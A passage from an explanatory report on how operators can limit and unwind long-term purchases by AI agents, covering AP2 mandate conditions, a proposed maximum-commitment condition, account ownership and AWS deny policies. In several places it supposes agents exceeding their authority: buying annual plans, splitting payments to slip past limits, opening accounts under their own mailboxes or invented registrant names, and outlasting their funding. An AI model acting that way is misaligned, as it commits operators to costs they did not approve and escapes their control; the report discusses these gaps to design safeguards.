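|---|---|---|
| Server | A fixed-term server with nothing more to pay | 31 December 2027 |
| Server | A prepaid AWS discount on a machine with a $2 monthly storage bill | Suspension possible from early February 2027, closure 30 days later |
| Domain | Nobody deletes it | Expires on 1 January 2037, may work until 15 February and is back on sale by about 22 March |
| Credits | The agent spends $1 a day | 10 April 2027 |
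| Credits | The agent spends nothing | About 1 January 2028 |

The early February date assumes that AWS bills the storage at the start of the month, that no other card is on file and that AWS acts at once, though it might wait longer. If AWS suspended the account on 3 February and nobody paid, the account would close on 5 March, and AWS would delete its contents from 4 May.

A program that needs all three purchases fails when the first of them ends. With the fixed-term server, the credits, which are the least expensive purchase, would end first, on 10 April. After that, the server could do little more than host an ordinary website. Once the server stopped too, the domain would lead nowhere unless somebody pointed it at another machine. The domain is therefore the least useful purchase to the agent, although it lasts the longest.

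Deleting the API key on 3 January would cut the program off from the paid model 97 days early. The program could still use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, if the agent had put one on the server. A server at $30 a month could probably run only a small model, and slowly. Until 6 January, the operator could also ask the registrar to delete the domain, and the registry would still credit the fee.

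An agent that planned ahead could make its credits last as long as its server. At $1 a day the credits run out in April, but at 27 cents a day they would last until the end of December, when the server stops.

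## Limiting contract length at the moment of payment

Much of this clean-up would be unnecessary if the operator could block a long purchase before the agent paid for it. Several payment systems now let a person set conditions in advance on how much an agent pays, whom it pays and when, and other parties check these conditions automatically. None of the systems described here has a condition on how long the purchased service lasts, but one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), lets others add conditions.

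Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent completes while its user is away, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026). Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets open standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is using it as a starting point in a payments working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment and had to build their own to test the protocol, so there is little practical experience to draw on.

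### Open and closed mandates

AP2 puts its conditions in mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. Either kind can be open, setting conditions in advance, or closed, authorising a single, final purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how these fit together when nobody is watching the agent:

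1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the operator approves them on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent picks the goods, and the seller returns a signed checkout that lists them.
3. The agent fills in closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key, which the open mandates name.
4. The seller tests the checkout against the conditions in the checkout mandate. The company that holds the payment details does the same for the payment mandate, and so does the card network if there is one.
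5. If everything passes, the payment goes through, and both sides issue signed receipts.

Ordinary program code has to do the checking, even when a language model handles the rest of the seller's communication, so a seller's chatbot can't treat a 12-month plan as close enough to a monthly one.

### The ten conditions

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight conditions, and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two more. The last column shows what each would do if the agent tried to buy the $360 year of server time.

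| Condition | What it limits | Effect on the one-year server |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recurrence | How often and how many times the agent may reuse the mandate | None on the first payment |
| Budget | The total of those payments | Blocks it if the total is below $360 |
| Amount range | The size of each payment | Blocks it if the maximum is below $360 |
| Allowed payees | Who receives the money | None if the provider is on the list |
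| Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account pays | None |
| Allowed payment initiators | Which companies may start a bank payment | None |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | Only through the conditions in that mandate |
| Execution date | When the payment may happen | None |
| Allowed merchants | Who sells the goods | None if the provider is on the list |
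| Line items | Which products the agent buys, and how many | Blocks it if the list has only the monthly plan |

Two of AP2's time limits restrict when an agent can pay, but neither limits the length of the service it buys. The execution date sets a window for the payment, and the mandate itself expires. In AP2's example, an open mandate for a pair of gold trainers expires after an hour. With the same expiry, a mandate to buy a domain would still leave enough time to register it for ten years. A short expiry is still useful because it gives the agent less time to buy anything, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that allows the agent to finish its task.

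The line-items condition comes closest to limiting contract length. The operator lists the ID and quantity of each acceptable product. If the provider sells a month and a year of the same server under different IDs, the operator can list one unit of the monthly plan. An attempt to buy the annual plan or 12 monthly plans would then fail. But the operator has to know the provider's catalogue in advance, which removes much of the benefit of letting an agent shop around. The method also doesn't work when one ID covers every contract length and the customer chooses the length at checkout.

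An operator who limits products this way also needs the reference condition, because that condition ties the payment to the mandate that contains the limits.

### A monthly limit that lets a year through

Suppose the operator expects twelve payments of $50 and signs a mandate that the agent may use monthly, up to 12 times, with a budget of $600. On the first day, the agent pays $360 for a year. This meets the recurrence condition, which compares each payment with the previous one, because there is no previous payment. It also meets the budget condition, because the total paid so far is less than $600.

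A maximum of $50 per payment would block this purchase. But if the registrar is also an allowed payee, the agent could spend the same $50 on four years of the domain. A spending limit has to be high enough for the largest legitimate payment, so the agent can spend that amount on something else.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar gap. In its example, a company approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and lets its agent correct the recipient of at most one. A spending cap on corrected payments must be at least 12 so that the agent can correct the largest, but that cap also lets it redirect all three small ones. If an attacker controls the agent before anyone can check which correction the company wanted, up to 24 units can go to the wrong recipients. A rule that allows only one correction reduces this to 16. The company wanted to limit the number of corrections,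 and a limit on money was a poor substitute. The same reasoning applies to the server's operator, who wants to limit the number of days.

Payment conditions can also fail to block a long contract when each payment is small. An agent might sign up for a discounted one-year contract with nothing upfront and $30 a month. Each payment would be within the $50 maximum and the monthly schedule, but the operator would be committed to paying $360 in total, even if it cancelled the card.

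### The seller checks its own sale

AP2 deliberately shows each party only part of the purchase. The seller receives the checkout mandate, which lists the items. The card network and the company that holds the payment details receive the payment mandate, which lists the payee, the amount and the card. This keeps banks from seeing what was bought, but it also leaves the seller best placed to check the contract's length. The seller receives more on day 1 if the annual plan goes through ($360) than if it does not ($50).

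The closed payment mandate could also include the contract length, which would reveal much less than the full list of items. But the agent signs that mandate, so the network would have to trust the agent to state the length correctly unless the seller had signed it too.

EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, has proposed Intent Services that would let the parties to a card payment register and look up what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A bank could then find out that the operator had authorised no more than 31 days, but to apply that limit it would also need to know that the agent was buying 365 days.

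Sellers do have a reason to check honestly. If a seller ignores a signed condition, the operator can use the signed checkout, the mandates and the receipts as evidence in a dispute, and the seller will have helped create that evidence. The strength of this incentive depends on the rules for disputes, which AP2 leaves to others. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, a seller may also delegate the checking to its payment processor or another technology provider. Such a firm might gain less from a longer contract, although a processor that earns a percentage of each sale would still gain something.

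A more thorough solution would be a checker that both sides trust. In Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi's *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent works inside a sealed program that controls its access to money and tools. The program allows each action only after checking the agent's mathematical proof that the action complies with the agreed clauses. In one example, an agent arranging a trip cannot commit more than €2,000 or book a hotel rated below 7 out of 10. A clause on contract length would fit the same design. The program would still need an accurate description of what each purchase does, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that enforcing a clause cannot correct mistakes in it.

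### Other systems have the same gap

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as proof that an agent did what its user asked and nothing more. Under the draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026), the network receives the payment details and the merchant receives the checkout, as in AP2. Software enforces the limits on amounts, payees and merchants. Descriptive fields such as the product's name and size are only for information, so "12 months" in a product name would not trigger a refusal. The user's conditions last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final authorisation lasts about five minutes, but these periods limit when the agent can pay, not the length of the contract it buys.

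The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardises checkout. Its *Checkout Capability* requires a person to complete each purchase on a trusted screen unless the parties support AP2's mandates. That person can refuse an annual plan if the screen shows the contract length. When the parties add AP2's mandates so that nobody has to be present, only AP2's ten conditions replace that person's judgement.

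In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in September 2025, the agent's platform gives the seller a payment token. The token works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. It can still pay for an annual plan if the price is within the maximum.

Virtual cards can restrict purchases by type of merchant, but a hosting company has the same merchant category whether it sells a month of service or a decade. Bank payments have similar controls. In Britain, Yapily's *Mandate Details* lists a maximum amount, a frequency, a range of dates and merchant category codes for recurring payments. A weekly limit that follows the calendar resets at midnight on Monday. If that limit is £60 and a domain costs £12 a year, an agent could buy five years late on Sunday and five more a few minutes later. For European digital identity wallets, *Recurring Payment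 Mandate* describes a mandate with a creditor, a purpose, a validity period and a recurrence. Its dates set when the creditor may charge the customer.

Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A program attached to the wallet can enforce spending rules without a bank. Zheng and colleagues tested their limit on the number of corrections with one such wallet, and it blocked the extra payments while letting all 37 legitimate sets of payments through. But an ordinary transfer contains a recipient and an amount, so the program can't check the contract's length unless the seller supplies it. No card company can reverse the payment later, so a check beforehand is more valuable. A published AP2 example uses its mandates with x402, a protocol for stablecoin payments, so a condition in the checkout mandate could cover these payments too.

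| System | What the operator can limit in advance | Limit on the length of the service |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The ten conditions above | Only by listing products with known terms |
| Verifiable Intent | Merchants, products, payees, amounts, budget, recurrence | As for AP2 |
| UCP without AP2 | Nothing, because a person approves each purchase | That person's judgement |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Seller, amount, expiry of the token | None |
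| Virtual cards | Amount, type of merchant, number of uses | None |
| British recurring bank payments | Amount, frequency, dates, type of merchant | None |
| Stablecoin wallets | Recipient, amount, number of payments | None without extra data from the seller |

### A maximum commitment length

Anyone can define a new AP2 condition by specifying a unique type, a schema and a rule for evaluating it. A proposal for Verifiable Intent and similar systems provides a precedent. In *Verifiable Intent*, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) define a family of conditions on the state of the outside world, such as whether a stock exchange is open. An independent party has to observe the fact and sign it, because neither the agent nor anyone else in the transaction can be relied on to report it. But the seller sets the length of a contract, so it is natural to state it in the checkout that the seller already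 signs.

The following condition is an illustration that no payment system has adopted. Its name begins with a reversed web domain, as AP2's *Agent Authorization* recommends, so that two organisations don't choose the same name.

```
{
  "type": "com.example.checkout.max_commitment",
  "max_days": 31,
  "latest_end": "2027-03-01",
  "max_balance": 10000,
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

| Field | Required | Meaning |
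|---|---|---|
| type | Yes | The name of the condition |
| max_days | Yes | The longest commitment allowed, counted from the day of purchase |
| latest_end | No | The date after which nothing the agent buys may still run |
| max_balance | No | The most the agent may pay for credits in one checkout, in cents. If this is missing, it may not buy any |
| currency | With max_balance | The currency of the balance |

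The agent must not withhold any of these fields. AP2 generally lets an agent show each party only the parts of a mandate that party needs, and a length limit the agent could leave out would be useless. The unit also has to be clear. AP2 defines its amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A payment company that read this figure as cents would refuse anything over about one dollar.

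For each item in the signed checkout, the seller would have to add the last day the service could run without another payment, the last day the customer could owe anything under the contract, whether the contract renews automatically, and whether the item is a balance to spend later. AP2's sample checkout has a price, a shipping policy and a return policy but no dates of this kind. When a seller uses AP2 with UCP, the new fields would go into UCP's checkout object. The central part of that object is already a list of items, according to UCP's *Schema Reference*.

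Let *t* be the day of purchase, *s* the last day of service and *o* the last day on which the customer could owe something. The commitment runs until *e*, the later of *s* and *o*, and its length in days is

*L* = *e* − *t* + 1

The seller's software then applies these rules to every item, and one failure is enough to refuse the whole checkout:

1. If any of the required information is missing, the item fails.
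2. If the item is a balance, it passes as long as all the balances in the checkout together cost no more than max_balance. The other rules do not apply to it.
3. If the contract renews without a new mandate, the item fails.
4. Otherwise, the item passes if *L* is at most max_days and *e* is no later than latest_end.

Sellers must refuse a mandate with an unknown condition. AP2 has an error code for conditions that a seller doesn't recognise or cannot check, and the agent can respond by asking its operator to approve the exact purchase. An operator could therefore use a limit on contract length before every seller supported it, but the agent would have to ask for approval each time it bought from a seller that did not.

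### The $600 example under the new condition

Suppose again that the agent starts a 30-day task on 1 January 2027. The operator allows an extra 30 days, so contracts can end no later than 1 March. The table includes the agent's original purchases and some alternatives.

| Offer on 1 January | Commitment ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server for a year, $360 | 31 December 2027 | Refused |
| Server for 30 days, $50 | 30 January 2027 | Allowed |
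| One-year server discount, $30 a month, nothing upfront | 31 December 2027 | Refused |
| A week of graphics processors, starting on 26 February | 4 March 2027 | Refused |
| Domain for ten years, $120 | 1 January 2037 | Refused |
| Domain for one year, $12 | 1 January 2028 | Refused, but the operator can approve it |
| API credits, $100 | A balance | Allowed |
| Server rented by the hour | The current hour | Allowed |

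The agent buys a month of server time and the credits, and the operator approves one year of the domain. These shorter terms came to $162 in the earlier calculation.

With only the 31-day limit and no latest_end, an agent could wait until the last day of the task and then buy another 31 days, and do so again a month later if its mandate allowed repeated use. With latest_end set, the agent can buy a second month of server time that ends on 1 March, but not a third. If the task overruns, the operator has to sign a new mandate, which is a good time to consider whether the project should continue.

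A limit on contract length does not cap total spending, so the operator still needs a spending limit. The agent that ran up $6,531 on Amazon in about a day seems to have rented by the hour, and every one of its servers would have met the limit on contract length.

### Credits

The expiry date of API credits is a poor guide to how long they will last, so the illustration limits the amount instead.

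That limit controls time only if the agent spends at a predictable rate. At $1 a day, an operator who wants credits to last no more than 31 days would allow $31. If the agent slows to 10 cents a day, the same $31 lasts 310 days. Even OpenAI's minimum purchase of $5 would last 50 days at that rate, longer than a 30-day task. Deleting the API key is a better way to stop an agent from using credits than predicting how fast it will spend them.

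The limit also applies to only one checkout at a time, because a seller cannot see what the agent has bought elsewhere. An agent could spend $100 with each of five sellers unless the payment mandate's budget prevented it.

### Automatic renewal

A monthly plan that renews automatically has a short term but no definite end. A free trial can be worse, since it might turn into an annual plan after 14 days. The illustration excludes both, but many sellers offer only plans that renew automatically. These sellers could let the agent turn off renewal before paying, so that the signed checkout describes a plan that ends.

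Alternatively, the agent could decide when to renew, instead of the merchant scheduling the next charge. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%. This arrangement suits a limit on contract length because each renewal is a new purchase that has to pass the check. EMVCo's draft suggests that such cases may need a record of the customer's wishes over time, partly because the customer might change or withdraw them.

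### Several short terms at once

An agent could try to buy twelve months separately so that no single contract looks long. This fails as long as the seller dates each month correctly. Contract length runs from the day of purchase, so if the last month is December 2027, it counts as a year-long commitment even though the service lasts only 31 days.

When an agent extends a contract, the seller must report the new end date rather than the number of days added. Suppose the agent buys 30 days of server time on 1 January and tries to add another 30 the next day. The server would then run until 1 March, which is 59 days away, so the extension exceeds the 31-day limit and fails. The agent can buy the extension from 30 January, when 1 March is exactly 31 days away.

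A voucher that starts when it is redeemed has no fixed end date. The seller should use the last day the service could run, or treat the voucher as a balance.

A one-month limit on contract length allows an agent to rent twelve servers for the same month, because no single rental lasts longer than a month. The quantity in the line-items condition is meant to prevent this.

### A term that the seller describes wrongly

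If a seller's database labeled an annual plan as monthly, the software would approve the purchase, and every signature would be valid. Aviv and colleagues make the broader point that AP2 protects information after somebody signs it, and that valid signatures do not guarantee that a purchase matches what the user wanted if the information was already misleading when signed.

A signed end date is still useful after payment. If the seller signed an end date of 30 January and the server is still running in February, the operator has good grounds to demand that the seller shut it down and refund the difference. However, someone has to check after delivery to notice the problem. A cruder test at the time of payment is to compare prices. If similar servers cost $50 a month, a price of $360 for 30 days is a reason to ask the operator.

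The agent drafts the mandate but the operator approves it, so some mistakes would be the operator's own. If an operator approves "365" when it meant "31", the limit will be 365.

### Resellers and marketplaces

A reseller may not know how long the underlying service lasts, and under the illustration it would have to find out or lose the sale. Aviv and colleagues describe a marketplace setup in which the agent deals with one visible merchant while other companies supply the item and the price. The marketplace would then be signing an end date that another company had given it.

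The simplest answer is to hold the visible seller to the date it signed and let it recover any loss from its supplier. An operator who doesn't want to rely on this can restrict the agent to named providers that sell their own services. AP2 allows a merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the customer's conditions to bring the customer back to confirm, which would be sensible when a term is vague.

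A reseller does not always lengthen the operator's commitment. It might hold a three-year contract with a cloud company but rent out servers by the month, in which case the operator owes only the reseller, and only for that month.

### Objections from sellers

Sellers might complain about the cost of adding the new fields, especially since they may have to add them to several protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win. But the information should be easy to supply, because a provider that sells fixed terms has to know when each one ends to run and bill it. A seller that does nothing would lose only purchases by agents with this condition, and the operator could still approve those by hand. Small sellers could leave the work to their payment processors.

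A more serious complaint is that sellers would lose annual contracts, which bring in money early and keep customers from leaving. They would lose some, and that is partly the intention. But a contract that an agent signed without its operator's real agreement is more likely to end in a complaint or a disputed charge. Mastercard lists disputed charges from unauthorised agent purchases among the risks to merchants. A record of the operator's approval would help the seller defend the sale.

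Sellers also don't yet know who would pay if a stated end date were wrong, because AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave disputes for others to settle. A cautious seller might therefore refuse to state an end date, and the condition would then block harmless purchases.

### Objections from buyers

Operators would lose some discounts, but the earlier calculations suggest that the loss is small when a task is short or likely to end early. They might also need guaranteed capacity, which providers may sell only for longer terms. In either case, operators can approve the longer contract themselves.

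People stop reading requests for approval when they get too many. There should be few if the limit on contract length suits the task. The example needs only one, for the domain, and the operator could avoid it by signing a separate mandate for a single domain with a limit of 366 days.

Operators may not want sellers to know when a project ends. A provider that sees a latest end of 1 March knows how long the customer will need its service and might offer a worse price. AP2 does not have this problem with budgets, because the budget condition is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. But the seller has to see a length limit to check it. An operator could reveal less by leaving out latest_end and giving only max_days, or could have an outside firm check the limit.

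The most important objection is that the condition applies only when the agent presents a mandate. If an account already holds a balance or a saved card, the agent may be able to order an annual plan from inside it without presenting a new checkout mandate. It may also be able to upgrade from a monthly to an annual plan this way, with the provider adding the charge to the next bill. Keeping balances small limits the loss when the agent spends from a balance. A single-use card prevents later charges, but it does not stop the agent from agreeing to a contract that the operator would still have to pay for. Preventing that requires limiting the agent's permissions inside the account, which the operator can do only if it controls the account.

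## Who owns the accounts that AI agents open

An operator can cancel a year of prepaid server time in a few minutes if the provider recognises the operator as the account owner. If the agent opened the account under its own email address, the operator may have to convince the provider's support staff that it owns the account before it can cancel the same server time.

Providers usually identify a customer by an email address, sometimes along with a legal name or company. Whoever controls that address can normally reset the password, replace the keys and close the account. The operator therefore needs to know who controls the address the agent signs up with.

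### Signing up through Stripe Projects

Stripe Projects lets a developer, or an agent working for one, sign up with more than 60 providers by typing commands. Cloudflare, which designed the underlying protocol with Stripe, describes these steps:

1. The user logs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and chooses one, such as a domain registration.
3. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the user's identity.
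4. If the email address of the Stripe login already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the user to grant access to it. Otherwise it opens a new account for the user.
5. Cloudflare returns a key, which the Stripe software stores and the agent can use.
6. For a paid service, Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, subject to the default limit of $100 a month, so the agent never sees the card number.

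The new account belongs to the person whose Stripe login was used. Render, a hosting company in the same catalogue, says that such accounts belong to the developer, not to Stripe. This suits an operator that used its own login, but if a contractor set up the project with a personal login, the providers will recognise the contractor as the owner, even if the operator paid for everything.

Stripe applies the $100 limit to each provider separately, so an agent that uses three providers can spend $300 a month. An operator that wants to limit total spending to $100 has to divide that amount among the providers itself. Kernel, which rents out web browsers for agents to control, may continue to charge a customer's existing payment method after the customer links the account, according to its *Stripe Projects*. Stripe's limit presumably doesn't cover those charges.

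Stripe's command-line tool has options that accept a provider's terms of service and answer confirmation prompts automatically. Stripe has stricter rules for companies in a private trial that lets them build the same service into their own products. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* tells these companies to get fresh approval from an authorised user before each purchase, upgrade or removal, and to keep coding agents from calling the system directly. An operator whose agent uses the command-line tool has to set such rules itself.

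### Keys that outlive the payment token

If the operator revokes the payment token on day 3, the seller can no longer use it to create a payment, and Stripe notifies the seller that the token is no longer valid, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The seller could suspend the account in response, but Stripe does not require this. Stripe also warns platforms not to assume that reaching a spending limit will delete a service or keep it available.

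The agent's key is a separate matter. Stripe offers several ways to cut a connection, and they do quite different things:

| Action | Effect on the service | Effect on the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the payment token | None in itself | None |
| Replace the service's key | Keeps running | The old key should stop working once the replacement is complete |
| Remove the service | The provider deletes it | May still work, so the operator has to ask the provider |
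| Unlink the service | Keeps running, but Stripe no longer manages it | May still work |
| Unlink the provider | Keeps running | The provider may still accept it |

Unlinking the provider may be the worst first step. It deletes Stripe's stored connection but leaves the provider's services in place, so the operator loses a convenient way to manage them. It is safer to remove the services first, check that the old keys no longer work, and then unlink the provider. Removing services cannot be undone and deletes their data, so the operator should copy anything it needs beforehand.

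If the provider reports that a key replacement is still pending, the trial version of Stripe's system offers no reliable way to find out later whether it finished, so the operator has to check with the provider.

Kernel gives a new customer's agent an access token and a refresh token. A refresh token normally lets its holder obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, so the agent may still have access after its first access token expires. An operator that wants to end that access should ask Kernel to cancel both tokens.

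All this comes from developer documentation, which describes how the systems should work. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an operator revoked an agent's payment token and recorded which keys still worked.

### An account that lasts an hour

Cloudflare also offers temporary accounts that end unless a person claims them within 60 minutes. Since 19 June 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026), an agent without a login has been able to put a small program online in one of these accounts. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* specifies that the person must sign in and complete the claim within the 60 minutes, not just open the claim link. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

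Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque write in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that the accounts are meant to let agents test their work when no person is there to sign up. An agent can write a program, put it online, look at the result and try again any number of times within the hour. The programmer Simon Willison tried the feature with an agent running GPT-5.5 and reports, in a piece also titled *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, that it worked as advertised.

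If nobody claims the account and the operator does nothing, the agent has at most an hour of computing power, rather than a year. However, the accounts are too limited to replace a prepaid server. They support small programs, a database of up to 100 megabytes and a few related services, and the agent cannot use them to register a domain.

The claim link is the weak point. Cloudflare warns that anyone who has it can take ownership of the account, so an agent that posts the link in a public log could give the account away. An agent with its own mailbox and a web browser might claim the account itself, since Cloudflare asks the claimant only to sign in or create an account. Before Cloudflare opens an account, the software must also solve a computational puzzle that typically takes 16 million calculations in a row. This makes it harder to open accounts in bulk but doesn't establish who the owner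 is.

### Registration with auth.md

Stripe Projects requires a Stripe login, and temporary accounts work only at Cloudflare. WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, proposed a more general scheme in May. Its *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) describes a text file that any service can publish on its website to tell agents how to register. The service can accept registrations in two main ways.

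In one arrangement, the company that runs the agent signs a statement that the agent is acting for a particular person. The service checks the signature and finds or creates an account under that person's verified email address. If the person later withdraws permission, the agent company sends the service a revocation message. An operator could therefore cut an agent off from many services without visiting each one, but revoking access does not cancel a subscription or return money.

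The other way is for users without such a company behind them. The user signs in to the service, sees a short code and reads it back to the agent. Services may also let an agent begin anonymously, with limited rights, and have a person claim the registration later. WorkOS's *Agent Registration* advises services to reserve sensitive operations for claimed registrations. A service that follows this advice could let an anonymous agent browse but not buy an annual plan.

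Once a person has claimed the registration, the agent's access token identifies both the agent and the person who authorised it. This helps an operator with 20 agents find out which one upgraded a subscription. But the service can issue long-lasting API keys instead of short-lived tokens. Some services also check tokens without contacting WorkOS, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires.

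The scheme works only if the email address belongs to the operator. An agent that supplies the address of a mailbox it controls could in principle get the code without the operator. Adoption is also incomplete. Cloudflare collaborated on the launch, but an August 2026 copy of its *auth.md* stated that Cloudflare did not yet support this kind of registration and directed agents to its existing login methods.

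The ways of opening an account lead to different answers when an operator wants to close one:

| How the agent got the account | Who can recover or close it |
|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | The person whose email address is on the Stripe login |
| Temporary account, unclaimed | Cloudflare deletes it after an hour |
| Temporary account, claimed | Whoever claimed it |
| auth.md, with a claim or a company vouching for the user | The person at the verified email address |
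| auth.md, anonymous and unclaimed | Depends on the service, which can limit or revoke the agent's rights |
| Ordinary sign-up with the agent's own email | The agent, unless the operator can get into its mailbox |

### Accounts inside one organisation

A company can avoid most of these problems by opening the accounts itself and adding agents as users with limited rights. The large cloud providers support this. At AWS, for example, a company can place many accounts in one organisation and attach a policy that limits what anyone in a given account can do, and the account's own administrators cannot override it.

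The following illustration would stop an agent from making several of the long purchases described so far:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering",
      "ec2:PurchaseCapacityBlock",
      "savingsplans:CreateSavingsPlan",
      "route53domains:RegisterDomain",
      "route53domains:RenewDomain"
    ],
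    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

Under this policy, the agent could still start a server billed by the hour, but it could not buy a Reserved Instance, a block of graphics processors or a Savings Plan. It also could not register or renew a domain. Unlike a mandate condition, the policy also blocks orders charged to a saved card.

A complete policy would also have to cover database reservations, software bought through AWS's marketplace and exchanges that lengthen a reservation, and somebody would have to update it when AWS introduced new products. Listing what the agent may do is safer than listing what it may not, but causes more interruptions when the agent needs something unexpected. AWS does not apply these policies to the account that manages the organisation, so the agent should never work there. The policy covers only AWS, so an agent with a general-purpose card could still buy a year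 of server time from another company.

### Buying long and lending short

A company that bans agents from making long purchases can still get the discounts by buying long-term commitments centrally and lending them to agents for short periods.

Suppose the company buys the server from the example for a year and lends it to one agent after another for 30-day tasks. The annual plan costs $30 a month whether or not the server is used, and monthly rental costs $50. The annual plan is therefore cheaper if agents use the server for more than 60% of the year, which means from the eighth month of use, as with a single long task. Renting by the month is cheaper for a company with only occasional tasks.

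The loan can be much shorter than the task. If the company renews it every day, an agent whose funding stops on day 3 can keep the server until day 4 at most. If the agent had bought a year of server time itself, it could have kept the server for another 362 days. The program that ends the loans has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. It should also erase the server between agents, or a program left by one agent could keep running during the next loan.

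Short loans add the risk that the renewal system breaks down. The company then has to choose between stopping every agent and letting them all continue without a limit. For most tasks, a reasonable compromise is to let the agents continue for a few hours and then stop them.

The company may not need a lending system for AWS reservations, because AWS by default applies a reservation bought in one account to matching servers in the organisation's other accounts. A central team can hold the three-year reservation while agents start and delete matching hourly servers, which get the lower price automatically. When an agent loses its funding and the company deletes that agent's server, the discount passes to the next agent with a matching server.

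In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes a similar division for money. A person holds the main wallet and creates smaller ones for agents, each with an allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum payment. The person can also withdraw money from the main wallet. When Cloudflare announced these wallets, it did not yet offer payments from them.

### Software seats and domain names

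Business software often has one company account with a seat for each user. If the agent has an ordinary seat, an administrator can remove it without affecting anyone else. But an agent that opened the account may itself be the administrator.

A purchase inside a shared account can also affect other people. Kernel allows an organisation only one active plan at a time, so an agent that upgrades for its own task upgrades everyone in the organisation. The top plan costs $200 a month, but the default spending limit there is often $50, in which case the charge would fail and the company would be protected.

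Stripe's catalogue includes AgentMail, an email service for agents. An agent could use an AgentMail address to sign up with other companies, and password resets for those accounts would go to that mailbox. An operator that closes the mailbox first to stop the agent may lose its best chance of recovering the other accounts. The operator should take over the mailbox, use it to find and recover those accounts, and then close it.

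Ownership of a domain depends on who is listed as the registrant, not on who paid for it. ICANN's agreement with registrars requires registrants to provide accurate contact details, and the registrar must verify an email address or phone number within 15 days of registration. If the registrant doesn't respond, the registrar has to check the details by hand or suspend the domain. Deliberately false details are grounds for suspending or cancelling it.

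If an agent registered a domain under an invented person's name, its operator may be unable to prove ownership. Under these rules, the operator can still report the false details, which could take the agent's website offline but would not give the operator the domain.

Lending an agent a subdomain is simpler than registering a separate domain for it. A company that owns example.com can lend an agent the address agent7.example.com at no extra charge from the registrar, and withdraw it by deleting one DNS record. The address may keep working afterwards, usually for minutes or hours, because browsers and other systems cache the record. An agent's behaviour, such as sending spam, can damage the reputation of the company's main domain, so a company might keep a separate domain for its agents.

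Lending a whole domain carries a legal risk. Under ICANN's rules, a registrant that lets somebody else use a name remains responsible for it. The registrant also accepts liability for harm from wrongful use, unless it promptly identifies the user to someone who has reasonable evidence of the harm. A company cannot pass this responsibility to its own agent, because the agent is not a separate person or company that it could identify.

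### Who is bound by the purchase

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract, but a person or company can use it to make one. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, the "electronic agents of the parties" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did. The parties are therefore the people or companies operating the software, and an operator cannot get out of an annual plan merely by showing that nobody reviewed it.

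The Ohio provision leaves the terms of the contract to the law that would otherwise apply. An operator that wants to undo the purchase has to rely on the seller's refund terms or on general contract law, for example by showing that the seller misled the agent about the length of the plan.

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it addresses unexpected purchases more directly. Under the text published by UNCITRAL (2025), a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who a purchase is attributed to. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

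There is an exception. The seller cannot rely on the agent's action if, in all the circumstances, two conditions hold:

- The operator could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the operator did not expect it.

The $360 server would probably fail both tests. Agents are known to make poor purchases, and the provider routinely sells annual plans and doesn't know that the task lasts only 30 days. The operator would have a much better case if a faulty agent ordered the same plan 400 times in an hour, or if the seller had received a signed mandate limiting contracts to 31 days and sold the agent a year anyway.

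This protection applies unless the parties agree otherwise, so sellers can weaken it. A provider's terms might make the customer responsible for everything done with its keys, expected or not. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for contracts between businesses that use automated systems. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. Such terms could settle in advance how a buyer can reverse an agent's mistake.

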